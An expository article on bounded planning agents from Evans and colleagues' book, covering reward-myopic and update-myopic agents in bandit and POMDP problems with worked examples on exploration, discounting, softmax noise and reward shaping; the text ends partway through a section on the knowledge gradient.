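# Reward-myopic and update-myopic agents: how a bounded planning horizon changes what an agent tries to learn

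## What does an agent have to consider when it plans and learns at the same time?

Reward-myopic and update-myopic agents are mathematical models of a decision-maker that looks only a limited distance into the future. A reward-myopic agent chooses each action as if the problem ended a fixed number of steps from now. An update-myopic agent counts every future reward but plans as if it will stop learning from observations after a fixed number of steps. Both names come from "Bounded Agents: Myopia for rewards and updates", a 2017 chapter of the online book *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan. The book's agents are short programs that readers can edit and run in a browser. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Evans worked, announced the book as a guide to building richer models of human planning, including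 biases and mental limits. The chapter focuses more narrowly on planning methods that are not optimal but need little computation.

Both agents simplify a calculation that an ideal agent would do in full. The calculation is easiest to follow in a world where the agent has nothing to learn.

### Planning with everything in view

The standard model of a sequential decision is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states $S$, the actions $A$ available in each state, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward $U(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. Evans and colleagues use the example of Bob, who leaves work hungry. His state is his position on a street grid, and his actions are steps in the four directions. Each step reduces his total reward by 0.1, and the restaurants give rewards between 1 (doughnuts) and 3 (the vegetarian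 salad bar).

Bob would get nowhere by judging a step on its immediate reward, since almost every step just costs 0.1. He has to add what the step leads to:

$$EU_s[a] = U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\left(EU_{s'}[a']\right)$$

Here $EU_s[a]$ is the expected utility of action $a$ in state $s$, $s'$ is the state that follows, and $a'$ is the action the agent will take there. The definition is recursive, and the recursion stops when time runs out or the agent reaches a final state such as a restaurant. The agent can therefore calculate expected utilities backwards from the end to the present choice.

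An agent's planning horizon is the number of future steps it considers when it chooses an action. A smaller example from the book shows how much depends on it. An agent stands at 0 on the number line and can step left, step right or stay. It receives a reward of 1 for each time step that it begins at 3, and no reward otherwise. With four steps left, it must move right immediately to earn anything, because it needs three steps to reach 3 and receives the reward on the fourth. If it looks only three steps ahead, every first move scores zero, so it has no reason to prefer right to left.

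To value an action now, the agent has to forecast its own later choices (the $a'$ in the formula), and the forecast can be wrong. Evans and colleagues compare this to a game in which the other player is the agent's future self.

### Planning with part of the world hidden

Usually the agent cannot see everything that matters. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) covers this case by adding a set of possible observations and a function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The agent knows how the world works but not which state it is in. It has only its history of actions and observations, which keeps getting longer. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2014) explains that the agent can discard this history if it keeps a probability distribution over the states. This distribution, called the belief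 state $b$, retains everything in the history that is relevant to the next decision.

After each action and observation, the agent revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') \propto O(s',a,o) \sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\, b(s)$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor $O$ then gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely, and rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1.

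MIT's 2026 course notes *From HMMs to POMDPs to Bandits* describe a slot machine that pays 1 with a probability of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. The agent starts with a belief of one third in each. Pulling the lever does not alter the machine, so the prediction step does not change the belief. If the agent wins, it multiplies each third by the corresponding chance of a win, which gives 0.033, 0.167 and 0.3. Dividing these by their sum, 0.5, gives a new belief of 0.067, 0.333 and 0.6. The expected payout of the next pull rises from 0.5 to 0.713. A loss would have lowered it to 0.287. The two results are equally likely and average out to 0.5, so before the pull the agent knows that its estimate will change but not whether it will rise or fall.

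### Bandits and the value of information

With several such machines, the agent faces a bandit problem, in which it repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") and learns their payoffs only by trying them. The textbook chapter *Exploration and Exploitation* (2022) gives clinical trials and network routing as real examples. Bandits are the simplest setting that combines planning and learning, because pulling an arm doesn't change the world, so there is "no future state to reason about, only future beliefs" (MIT notes).

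Exploration means taking an action partly for what it will reveal. Suppose machine A is the one just described and machine B gives a reward of exactly 0.6 every time. With one pull left, the agent should choose B, since A's expected reward is only 0.5. With more pulls left, trying A first gives up 0.1 in expected reward but can improve later choices. After a win, A's expected reward rises to 0.713 and the agent stays with it. After a loss, the agent switches to B and gets 0.6. Each later pull therefore gives 0.657 on average, 0.057 more than if the agent had always chosen B. Two later pulls are enough to make up for the initial loss of 0.1, but one is not, so the agent should start with A if it has three pulls but not if it has two.

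That gain is the value of information, which is what the agent can expect to gain by choosing after an observation instead of before it. If B's payment rises to 0.75 and A stays the same, one pull of A would still shift the agent's belief about A just as far. But even a win would raise its estimate of A only to 0.713, which is below B's payment, so the agent would choose B next whatever it saw. In this framework, an observation that cannot change a later choice has no value, however much it changes the agent's beliefs.

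### Softmax choice

Agents also pull inferior arms by accident, and the usual model of such slips is softmax choice. The agent picks each action with a probability that rises with its expected utility:

$$C(a;s) \propto e^{\alpha\, EU_s[a]}$$

Evans and colleagues call $\alpha$ the noise parameter, although a larger $\alpha$ means less noise. At $\alpha = 0$ the agent chooses at random, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit, the probability that it takes the best action approaches 1.

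*Exploration and Exploitation* gives an example in which every win probability is equally likely at the outset. After $w$ wins and $\ell$ losses, an arm's expected chance of a win is then $(w+1)/(w+\ell+2)$. This is 2/3 for an arm with one win and no losses, and 5/7 for an arm with four wins and one loss. If the agent counts only the next pull, it picks the worse arm 48.8% of the time when $\alpha = 1$ and less than 1% of the time when $\alpha = 100$.

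A softmax agent is also less likely to make a mistake when the mistake would lose more utility. The book's hiker, Alice, may wander between routes of similar length but will rarely walk off a steep hill. Her plans account for the chance that she will stumble later, because the recursion draws the future action $a'$ from the same noisy rule. In a bandit problem, a softmax agent learns as much from its stray pulls as from any others, even though it gave that learning no weight when it made them. Its exploration may be accidental, but an observer who sees only the pulls could easily mistake it for curiosity.

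### The fully farsighted agent

The ideal against which to measure both short-sighted agents is the fully farsighted agent, the Bayesian agent that counts every future reward and every future observation. It treats its own belief as the state of the problem and plans over the beliefs it might come to hold. With $t$ steps remaining, the best total it can expect is

$$V_t(b) = \max_a \left[ U(b,a) + \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\, V_{t-1}(b^{a,o}) \right]$$

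where $U(b,a)$ is the average immediate reward under belief $b$, and $b^{a,o}$ is the belief that the agent would hold after action $a$ and observation $o$. This is the MDP recursion again, with beliefs in place of states and a perfect chooser in place of a noisy one. Nobody has to add a bonus for curiosity. The agent picks its best next action separately for each possible observation, and the value of information falls out of that.

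*Exploration and Exploitation* solves the smallest interesting example, with two unknown arms, two pulls, and every win probability equally likely at the start. The first pull is worth 1/2 on either arm. After a win, the agent repeats the arm, which is now worth 2/3. After a loss, it switches to the untouched arm, which is worth 1/2. The total expected value is $1/2 + 1/2 \cdot 2/3 + 1/2 \cdot 1/2 = 1.083$. An agent that had to fix both pulls in advance could expect 1, so the first observation is worth 0.083.

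Farsightedness matters more when observations are useful only in combination. In the earlier example with machine B at 0.75, a single pull of A could not change the agent's choice, but two wins in a row would raise its estimate for A to 0.799. With fifty pulls to go, the agent could try A, return to B at the first loss, and stay with A for the remaining 48 pulls if it wins twice. Compared with always taking B, the agent would expect to lose about 0.27 on the two trial pulls and gain 0.84 on the rest. The first observation is worth having only because a second may follow, so an agent has to plan through both to recognize its value.

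### What the calculation costs

Even in a fully visible world, the recursion branches at every step. The agent on the number line has three moves each time, so the number of possible futures triples with each further step. But different sequences of moves often lead to the same state. For example, there are three ways to be back at 0 after two steps, and a program that stores its result for 0 needs to compute it only once. Evans and colleagues note that when results are stored this way, the running time grows only polynomially in the number of states and steps.

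Hidden states remove most of this saving, because different histories usually lead to different beliefs. A full plan for a POMDP must specify an action for every sequence of observations that might occur. With just two actions and two possible observations, there are 2 such plans for one step, 8 for two, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and more than two billion for five. Ross and colleagues give the general formula for this growth. Most of the ingenuity in exact methods goes into discarding plans that can never be best.

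No algorithm is likely to escape this in general. Fully observed problems can be solved in polynomial time, but Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that finite-horizon problems with partially observed states are PSPACE-complete. This means they are as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, a class that most theorists expect to be harder than the NP-complete problems. The same proof makes it unlikely that an agent could quickly compute optimal actions as it goes, even after unlimited preparation. With an infinite horizon, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. Approximate planners have improved a great deal since 1987, but as *Decision, Inference, and Information* (2025) notes, these worst-case results still hold.

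Some bandit problems can be solved exactly, so Evans and colleagues are too sweeping when they describe even these problems as intractable. *Exploration and Exploitation* puts the number of belief states for $n$ arms with win-or-lose payoffs and $h$ pulls at the order of $h^{2n}$. A computer can manage the roughly $10^8$ states for two arms and a hundred pulls, but not the $10^{40}$ for ten arms and the same number of pulls. If the pulls go on forever and later rewards count for steadily less, the Gittins index gives an efficient exact solution. It scores each arm separately, and the agent pulls the arm with the highest score.

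### Shorter horizons and replanning

Outside such special cases, the usual way to reduce computation is to plan fewer steps ahead. Robot planners build a tree of possible actions and observations that grows exponentially with depth, so they routinely cut it off at a finite horizon even when the task has no end, as *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) describes. Ecologists who manage wildlife they can only partly observe face the same computational problem, and *Partial observability and management of ecological systems* (2022) concludes that most of their problems need approximate solutions. The shortest horizon is one step, which the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* calls "greedy or myopic". Its example of a longer horizon is a doctor who has time to run a test before treating a patient and so has to plan two stages. A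 doctor who planned only one stage would count the cost of the test but not its benefit.

An agent can replan at every step, so a short plan does not commit it permanently to short-sighted behaviour. It carries out only the first action of its plan, observes what happens, updates its belief and plans again with the horizon moved one step on. In a problem of 1,000 steps, an agent that looks five steps ahead chooses its first action for the rewards up to step 5, its second for those up to step 6, and so on. It does not have to plan for beliefs that it never comes near. Ross and colleagues note that a complete policy computed in advance can take hours or days to recompute after a small change in the environment, while some replanning agents can carry on without that delay. However, the agent must finish planning before each move is due.

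Replanning partly makes up for a short horizon. The agent on the number line that looks three steps ahead sees no reward from 0, but if a random slip moves it to 1, it replans, finds the reward within three steps, and walks to it. Without the slip, it could stay at 0 indefinitely.

The planner also has to assume something about what happens after its cutoff, and a poor assumption can distort what it tries to learn. QMDP, a popular approximation, assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after one step. It is fast, but Ross and colleagues point out that it makes actions that only gather information seem worthless, because the agent expects to get that information anyway. The update-myopic agent makes the opposite mistake and expects to stop learning.

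## What does a reward-myopic agent do, and when does it stop exploring?

Evans and colleagues leave the equations for the reward-myopic agent as an exercise. Its cutoff, $C_g$, is the number of steps whose rewards it counts. To apply the cutoff, the solution adds a counter $d$ to the expected-utility recursion, which records how far in the future an imagined action lies. The action that the agent is about to take has $d = 0$, the one after it has $d = 1$, and so on:

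$$EU_b[a,d] = U(b,a) + \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\; \mathbb{E}_{a'}\left(EU_{b^{a,o}}[a',d+1]\right) \quad \text{if } d < C_g - 1$$

$$EU_b[a,d] = U(b,a) \quad \text{if } d = C_g - 1$$

Here $a'$ is the action the agent expects to take next, once it holds the new belief $b^{a,o}$. The recursion also stops if the problem ends first. With $C_g = 1$, the agent counts only the immediate reward, so it is greedy. If $C_g$ is at least as long as the problem, the agent counts all future rewards and is fully farsighted.

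A reward-myopic agent's belief still changes within its planning window. An agent with $C_g = 2$ gives some weight to what its first action will reveal because its second action can use that information, but it ignores any later use.

At each real step the agent resets $d$ to 0 and plans again. So without softmax noise, an agent with $t$ steps left acts exactly as a farsighted agent would with $\min(t, C_g)$ steps left. Its last $C_g$ choices are optimal given what it knows by then, though it may know very little.

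Because the agent replans, it also misjudges its future self. With $C_g = 5$, it expects to count only four steps when it makes its next choice, because the fifth lies beyond the present cutoff, but it will actually count five.

### How a cutoff differs from discounting

Economists usually model impatience with a discount function, which multiplies a reward by a weight that shrinks with the delay $d$. An exponential discounter uses the weight $\delta^d$, with $\delta$ below 1. A hyperbolic discounter uses $1/(1+kd)$, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. The reward-myopic agent also has a discount function, with a weight of 1 for delays up to $C_g - 1$ and 0 for longer delays.

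Evans and colleagues give the example of a choice between $100 after 30 days and $110 after 31 days. An exponential discounter with $\delta = 0.95$ per day values these at about $21 and $22. On day 30 it values them at $100 and $104.50, so it still prefers to wait. A hyperbolic discounter with $k = 2$ also prefers the $110 at first, valuing it at $1.75 and the $100 at $1.64. But on day 30 it values the $110 at only $37, so it takes the $100.

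A reward-myopic agent with a cutoff of ten days changes its mind in the other direction. Before day 21, it considers neither payment. On day 21, the $100 is within the cutoff but the $110 is still one day beyond it, so the agent prefers the $100. On day 22, both payments are within the cutoff, and it prefers the $110. The agent loses $10 if it must make a binding decision on day 21, but nothing if it can wait a day.

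A *naive* hyperbolic discounter assumes that its future self will share its present preferences, so it expects to be more patient than it will be, whereas a reward-myopic agent expects to be more short-sighted than it will be. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a naive discounter whose walk takes her past a doughnut shop, and who doesn't foresee that she will want to stop there once she is close. A reward-myopic walker could also end up with a doughnut, but only because a better restaurant was too far away for it to consider.

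The two agents differ more sharply on procrastination. Suppose doing a task gives a reward of $-1$ immediately and $4$ the next day, and each day of delay reduces the $4$ by $0.1$. For a naive hyperbolic discounter with $k = 2$, working today is worth $-1 + 4/3 = 0.33$ and working tomorrow is worth $-1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45$. It waits, makes much the same comparison the next day, and ends up doing the work at the deadline. A reward-myopic agent doesn't put this task off until the deadline under any cutoff. With $C_g = 1$, it counts only the $-1$ and never does the work, and with $C_g = 2$ or more, it does the work on the first day.

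A cutoff and a discount can have almost the same effect on exploration, though. In another of the book's examples, a skier takes ten yearly holidays. Tahoe is worth 1 for certain, while Chile is worth 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. (The book also includes Switzerland, which this comparison doesn't need.) Trying Chile gives an average of 0.5 on the first trip and 1.4 on each later trip, since the skier can return to Tahoe after a bad holiday. With $C_g = 2$, Chile scores 1.9 and Tahoe scores 2, so the skier chooses Tahoe. An exponential discounter that halves the weight of each successive trip gets almost the same scores, because its nine later trips have a combined weight of about one full trip. With $C_g = 3$, Chile scores 3.3 and Tahoe scores 3, so the skier chooses Chile.

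A short cutoff also has a different cause from a preference for early rewards. The economics paper *Myopia and Discounting* models people who need mental effort to picture the future. They reverse their preferences systematically but don't want to commit themselves in advance, because their problem is poor foresight rather than poor self-control. They discount less when they have more experience or more time to think. The reward-myopic agent is a cruder model, with a sharp cutoff instead of a blurred view of the future, but its impatience also comes from limited computation. Evans and colleagues say its main practical advantage over the hyperbolic discounter is speed.

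### Chocolate or champagne

The effect of the cutoff on learning is easiest to calculate when one trial reveals everything. In the book's example, one arm always gives chocolate, with utility $c$. The other arm gives champagne, with utility 20, either every time or never. The agent assigns a probability of 0.3 to the second arm giving champagne every time.

Suppose the agent counts $k$ steps and $c$ is below 20. If it tries the unknown arm and finds champagne, it stays there and collects $20k$. If it finds nothing, it takes chocolate on the remaining $k-1$ steps. Trying the arm is therefore worth

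$$0.3 \cdot 20k + 0.7 \cdot c(k-1),$$

and staying with chocolate is worth $ck$. Trying wins when

$$c < \frac{6k}{0.3k + 0.7}.$$

Postponing the trial by a step never helps, since it leaves less time to enjoy the champagne.

| Steps counted ($k$) | The agent tries the unknown arm if chocolate is worth less than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 11.25 |
| 10 | 16.2 |

With ten trials and chocolate worth 12, a farsighted agent tries the unknown arm first and expects a total of 135.6. An agent with $C_g = 3$ chooses chocolate and learns nothing from it, so it makes the same choice on every trial and finishes with 120. Replanning can't help, because the agent's belief never changes and its planning window only gets shorter as the end approaches. With $C_g = 4$, it would have tried the unknown arm on the first trial.

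No single window is long enough for every value of $c$. If chocolate is worth 18, the agent needs a window of more than 21 steps, and if it is worth 19, the agent needs a window of 45, provided the problem lasts that long. The smaller the possible improvement, the more times the agent must receive it to make up for a trial that will probably be wasted.

In a footnote to this example, Evans and colleagues write that a reward-myopic agent will *never* explore if there is no noise in its actions or surroundings. This is true for $C_g = 1$ if exploring means giving up some immediate reward for information. That agent will still pull the unknown arm if chocolate is worth less than 6, and it will learn from the result, but it pulls the arm only for the expected champagne. The footnote is wrong for longer cutoffs. If chocolate is worth 8, an agent with $C_g = 2$ gives up 2 in immediate expected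 reward to try the unknown arm, because it expects a total reward of 17.6 over two steps, compared with 16 from choosing chocolate twice. In the chapter's main text, they make the more careful claim that the agent won't explore if the benefits of exploring come only after the cutoff.

The thresholds also matter when inferring preferences from behaviour. If an agent chooses chocolate ten times in a row, that implies $c$ is above 16.2 for a farsighted agent, but only above 6 for a greedy one.

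### Giving up after bad luck

When payoffs are random, a greedy agent can try the better arm and still abandon it for good. Suppose the agent knows nothing about two slot machines, so its estimate for each is again $(w+1)/(w+\ell+2)$. Machine X pays 1 on 90% of pulls and machine Y on 60%. The agent starts with X and, with probability 0.1, loses. Its estimate for X drops to 1/3, so it switches to Y, for which its estimate is still 1/2.

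It will not return to X unless its estimate for Y also falls to 1/3. With a little algebra, this happens when $2w - \ell$ reaches $-1$, where $w$ and $\ell$ count the wins and losses on Y. Each win raises that score by 2 and each loss lowers it by 1. Let $x$ be the probability that the score ever falls one point below its present level. A loss achieves this immediately, while a win means the score has to fall three points instead, so

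$$x = 0.4 + 0.6x^3.$$

The relevant solution is $x = 0.457$. In the other 54% of cases, the agent never plays X again. So in at least 5.4% of the runs that begin with X, the agent abandons the better machine for good after a single loss and earns 0.3 less per pull, on average, for the rest of the game.

A more general result covers arms the agent never tries. It assumes that the agent has $C_g = 1$ and no noise, that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, that what the agent learns about one arm tells it nothing about the other, and that nature draws the arms from the agent's prior. Let the agent's initial estimates be $m_1$ for the first arm and a lower $m_2$ for the second. The agent pulls the first arm until its estimate for that arm falls to $m_2$ or below, if it ever does. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent ever tries the second arm.

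As with the slot machine earlier, the agent's future estimates must average out to its present one. When it switches, its estimate for the first arm is at most $m_2$. If it never switches, that estimate is at most 1. Therefore

$$m_1 \le q\,m_2 + (1-q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad 1 - q \ge \frac{m_1 - m_2}{1 - m_2}.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the number of pulls. For example, suppose the first machine wins with probability 0.4 or 0.8, equally likely, and the second, as before, with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. The initial estimates are 0.6 and 0.5. The estimate for the first machine can never exceed 0.8, so 0.8 can replace the 1 in the bound, and the agent has at least a one-in-three chance of never trying the second machine. Independently, there is a one-in-three chance that the second machine wins with probability 0.9. So in at least one case in nine, the agent never tries a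 machine whose probability of winning is at least 0.1 higher than the first machine's.

### Exploration by accident

Softmax noise removes one of those four conditions, so the failure is no longer permanent. In the game with X and Y, suppose the agent estimates X's average reward at 1/3 and has learned that Y's is about 0.6. With $\alpha = 10$, noise makes it pull X about 6.5% of the time. If X wins, its estimate rises to 1/2, and the agent now pulls it 27% of the time. After another win, X's estimate is 3/5, level with Y's. Each win makes the next pull of X more likely, even though the agent planned none of this.

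Evans and colleagues demonstrate the idea on two bandit problems, using an agent with $C_g = 1$ and $\alpha = 10$. In the two-armed problem, one arm pays 1.5 with probability 0.25 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.5. The second arm has the higher expected reward (0.5 against 0.375), but under the agent's prior the first looks better (0.75 against 0.5). They report that the agent's average reward over 100 trials is close to the ideal 0.5.

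This is a weak test because it is hard to distinguish good play from random play in a single 100-trial run. An agent that chose at random would average 0.44, and a run's average varies by about 0.05 by chance. Even after learning the true payoffs, an agent this noisy picks the worse arm 22% of the time, because the arms' payoffs differ by only 0.125.

Noise matters more in the three-armed problem, which lasts 40 trials. The arms pay 3 with probability 0.1, 1 with probability 0.5, and 2 with probability 0.5, so the last is the best, with an average of 1. The agent starts with estimates of 1.5, 0.5 and 1. A greedy agent without noise would usually reach the best arm quickly, since one loss on the first arm lowers its estimate to 0.86. But in 18% of runs it would lose three times on the first arm and twice on the best one before winning anything. The best arm would then have the lowest estimate,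 0.40, and a noiseless agent could pull other arms for the rest of the run. At that point the agent with $\alpha = 10$ still picks the best arm 17% of the time. Once it knows the payoffs, it picks that arm on 99% of pulls, because the gaps between the arms are much wider in this problem.

For broader evidence, the book cites Kuleshov and Precup's *Algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2014), which compared six bandit algorithms on problems with 2, 5, 10 and 50 arms, at three levels of randomness in the payoffs. They ran each experiment for 1,000 turns and repeated it 1,000 times, each time drawing new average payoffs for the arms between 0 and 1. They scored the algorithms mainly by total regret, the reward an algorithm loses by not choosing the best arm every time. Softmax choice, applied to simple running averages, had the lowest regret in nine of the twelve settings. In the other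 three, with very random payoffs and ten arms or fewer, it came second.

However, they tuned the noise separately for each setting, and it mattered a great deal. The table gives the total regret they reported for softmax choice with ten arms, with their temperature converted to $\alpha$. Each column uses a different standard deviation for a single payoff.

| $\alpha$ | Deviation 0.01 | Deviation 0.1 | Deviation 1 |
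|---|---|---|---|
| 1,429 | 4.3 | 12.6 | 118.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 11.4 | 112.6 |
| 200 | 4.2 | 11.0 | 110.3 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 8.2 | 101.9 |
| 20 | 19.9 | 19.7 | 87.9 |
| 10 | 54.1 | 53.5 | 95.4 |

The book's setting of $\alpha = 10$ does reasonably well when payoffs are very random. With a deviation of 0.1, its regret is more than six times that of the best setting. (It would still easily beat random choice, which has a regret of about 409.)

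The top of the table also suggests that noise caused less of the exploration than it might appear. Kuleshov and Precup started every estimate at 1, the highest average an arm could have, so an untried arm nearly always looked better than a tried one. Even an agent without noise would therefore sample all ten arms before settling on one. Trying each arm once adds 4.1 to regret on average, and regret was 4.2 to 4.3 when there was almost no noise and payoffs were almost constant, so the optimistic starting estimates explain practically all the exploration in that case. Noise helped more when payoffs were very random and one pull could mislead, but even then the best noise level reduced regret by only about a quarter compared with almost no noise.

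Constant noise also hurts performance in the long run, because the agent keeps making mistakes at a steady rate after it has nothing left to learn. Its regret grows linearly with the number of turns, whereas the regret of the best algorithms grows only logarithmically. An agent can avoid this by reducing its noise over time. Kuleshov and Precup kept the noise fixed because earlier experiments had found no practical advantage in reducing it, and that may well be true over 1,000 turns.

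Accidental exploration works in bandit problems because a single unintended action is enough to sample any arm. If the agent instead needs three unlikely moves in a row to reach something informative, and makes each with a probability of 6.5%, it will succeed about once in 3,700 attempts.

### Paying a short-sighted agent to explore

A designer can instead keep the cutoff and change the rewards the agent expects before it. The simplest way is to give the agent optimistic starting estimates. In the chocolate problem, a greedy agent tries the unknown arm at $c = 12$ if the designer sets its prior probability of champagne above 0.6 instead of at 0.3. The agent then starts with a false belief, but one trial corrects it.

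An exploration bonus leaves the belief alone and adds to the reward. UCB1, one of the algorithms that Kuleshov and Precup tested, tries each arm once and then always picks the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the arm's average payoff so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the agent has pulled it, and $t$ is the turn. Apart from the bonus, this is a greedy agent with $C_g = 1$. At turn 100, an arm with four pulls gets a bonus of 1.52 and an arm with 96 pulls gets 0.31. The bonus on a neglected arm keeps growing, so one unlucky loss can't exclude it for ever, and UCB1 does achieve logarithmic regret.

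In the experiments, UCB1 settled on good arms more slowly than softmax and did badly with many arms. UCB1-Tuned, a variant that adjusts the bonus to how much each arm's payoffs vary, beat softmax in the three settings where softmax came second.

Kuleshov and Precup also simulated a trial of two treatments for opioid addiction, with 360 patients and a two-week wait for each result. In the real trial, one treatment worked for 77% of in-patients and the other for 22%. UCB1-Tuned averaged 241 successes, softmax 239 and UCB1 228, compared with 154 for random assignment. They claim a gain of "at least 50%", but at those success rates an even split should give about 178 successes, so the gain may be closer to a third. The treatments differed so much that softmax's random exploration worked about as well as UCB's exploration bonuses.

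UCB1's bonus doesn't depend on how much time is left. For the chocolate problem, a designer can calculate the exact bonus that makes a greedy agent choose as a farsighted one would. The information is worth $0.3(20 - c)$ on each of the remaining $k - 1$ steps. With ten steps and chocolate worth 12, the bonus is 21.6. Adding the expected reward of 6 from the pull itself gives 27.6, well above the 12 from chocolate. But the designer has to remove the bonus after the first trial, or the agent will keep pulling an empty arm to collect it. The designer also needs to know $c$, the prior and the number of steps left, and calculating the bonus from them requires the planning that the short cutoff was supposed to avoid.

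When the agent has to travel to reach a reward, the bonus must guide it along the way. Evans and colleagues give the example of a mountain whose climb gets more exhausting all the way to the summit, and they suggest artificial short-term rewards as a proxy for long-term expected utility. Reinforcement learning researchers call this reward shaping. One method is to assign every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$ for how promising it is, and give the agent a bonus of $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ when it moves from $s$ to $s'$. If the scores equal the true expected utility of continuing from each state, even an agent with $C_g = 1$ acts optimally, because ranking actions by immediate reward now gives the same order as the full recursion.

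Rougher scores can be enough. For example, on the number line from the previous section, where the agent earns 1 for each step that it begins at 3, let $\Phi$ be minus the distance to 3. The bonus is then 1 for a step towards 3, −1 for a step away, and 0 for staying put. With this bonus, even an agent with $C_g = 1$ walks straight to 3 and stays there.

The penalty for stepping away from the goal is essential. Suppose a designer who wants to keep the horizon short, for speed or for safety, gives a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal and no penalty for leaving. An agent with $C_g = 2$ that has reached the goal at state 3 can stay and get 2 over the next two steps, or step off and come back for a total of 4. It therefore keeps stepping off and coming back until time runs out, and earns the real reward on only half of its steps.

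## What does an update-myopic agent do?

An update-myopic agent counts every reward until the problem ends, but saves computation by assuming that it will soon stop learning. It plans to learn from only the next $C_m$ observations, where $C_m$ is its cutoff, and to make all later choices using the belief it has reached by then. Because it counts later rewards, it doesn't need the bonuses and shaping rewards from the previous section, which make up for the rewards a reward-myopic agent ignores.

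Suppose an agent with $C_m = 1$ has a hundred pulls left on a row of slot machines. For each machine, it works out what it might learn from pulling it next, which machine it would then prefer, and how much that machine would pay over the other 99 pulls. It plans as if it will learn nothing from those 99 pulls, even if it loses every time. It does learn from them, however, because it plans again before each pull, and each new plan includes learning from one more observation.

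### The formal model

Evans and colleagues define the agent with the delay counter $d$ from the previous section. The expected utility of an action is

$$EU_b[s,a,d] = U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s',o,a'}\left(EU_{b'}[s',a',d+1]\right)$$

Here $s$ is a possible state of the world, including the parts the agent can't see, and $b$ is what the agent would believe at that point. The formula includes both because the imagined future self chooses actions based on $b$ but receives rewards that depend on $s$. The agent calculates an action's value by averaging over the states it considers possible.

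No reward drops out of this recursion, however large $d$ becomes. The cutoff appears only in the rule for the next belief:

$$b'(s') \propto I_{C_m}(s',a,o,d) \sum_s T(s,a,s')\, b(s)$$

$$I_{C_m}(s',a,o,d) = \begin{cases} O(s',a,o) & \text{if } d < C_m \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When $d$ is below $C_m$, this is the usual Bayesian update. From the cutoff onwards, the factor is 1 for every state, so the observation has no effect and only the sum, which predicts the result of the action, remains. A person walking through a strange city would still know that two steps north had taken them two blocks north, but they would imagine arriving at a restaurant without noticing whether it was full. In a bandit problem, a pull doesn't change the machines, so the imagined belief stays the same after the cutoff.

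A small bandit problem shows the effect of different values of $C_m$. An agent has pulled an old machine five times, with three wins and two losses, and has never tried a new one. If it started by treating every win probability as equally likely, it now estimates the chance of winning at 4/7 (0.571) for the old machine and 1/2 for the new one. It has four pulls left and chooses without noise.

With $C_m = 1$, the agent expects to learn only from the next pull. If it tries the new machine and wins, its estimate for that machine rises to 2/3, and it plans to stay there for the remaining three pulls. If it loses, the estimate falls to 1/3, and it plans to go back to the old machine. Its expected total is $1/2 + 3 \times (1/2 \cdot 2/3 + 1/2 \cdot 4/7) = 2.357$. If it starts with the old machine, even a loss only lowers that machine's estimate to 1/2, the same as the new one's, so it expects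 no gain from switching and its expected total is $4 \times 4/7 = 2.286$. The agent chooses the new machine because its expected total is higher.

With $C_m = 2$, the agent also plans for what it may learn from the second pull. If the new machine wins and then loses, the agent's estimate for it returns to 1/2, and the agent can go back to the old one. The old machine also becomes a better first choice, because the agent can now foresee switching to the new one after a loss.

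With $C_m = \infty$, the agent is fully farsighted. Here any cutoff of 3 or more has the same effect, because no decisions remain after the fourth pull.

| Cutoff | Expected total, old machine first | Expected total, new machine first |
|---|---|---|
| $C_m = 1$ | 2.286 | 2.357 |
| $C_m = 2$ | 2.357 | 2.381 |
| $C_m = \infty$ | 2.357 | 2.381 |

All three agents choose the new machine, but the one with $C_m = 1$ exaggerates the advantage. It treats the next pull as its last chance to learn, so trying the new machine later doesn't occur to it as an alternative to trying it now. With three pulls left, this affects its preference. It favours the new machine by 1.738 to 1.714, whereas a farsighted agent values both at exactly 1.75. So short-sightedness about learning can make an agent slightly too keen to explore at once. (It can also make an agent too reluctant, when one observation is useless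 without a second.)

### A future self that learns more than expected

The agent with $C_m = 1$ expects 2.357 from its four pulls but averages 2.381. The difference comes from the case in which the new machine wins and then loses. The agent had planned to stay with the new machine regardless, but after the loss it updates and switches back.

Evans and colleagues compare this mistake to that of the naive hyperbolic discounter, but the consequences are different. The naive discounter overestimates its patience, so it makes plans that it later abandons and ends up worse off. An update-myopic agent underestimates how much it will learn, and if its prior is right and its choices aren't noisy, it does at least as well on average as it expected. Each time it replans, it can use one more observation than its old plan allowed for, and because it can ignore that observation, having it can't lower the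 total it expects.

A footnote in the paper describes similar errors in standard reinforcement learning. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from experience, assuming the agent will always take the best-looking action afterwards. In practice the agent also takes random actions to explore, and the estimates ignore them. SARSA, a related method, does account for the random actions, but it still doesn't work out how exploring later could make an action worthwhile now. For instance, walking to a busy street might be useful only because the walker will then look around.

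### The knowledge gradient

In a bandit problem with $C_m = 1$, the whole recursion collapses into a short formula. Let $\mu_a$ be the agent's present estimate of arm $a$'s average reward, and let $s$ be the number of pulls left, including this one. After the pull, the agent has new estimates $\mu'$, and it expects them never to change again. It therefore plans to pull whichever arm now has the highest estimate on all $s-1$ remaining pulls. Pulling arm $a$ is worth

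$$\mu_a + (s-1)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_b \mu'_b \mid a\right].$$

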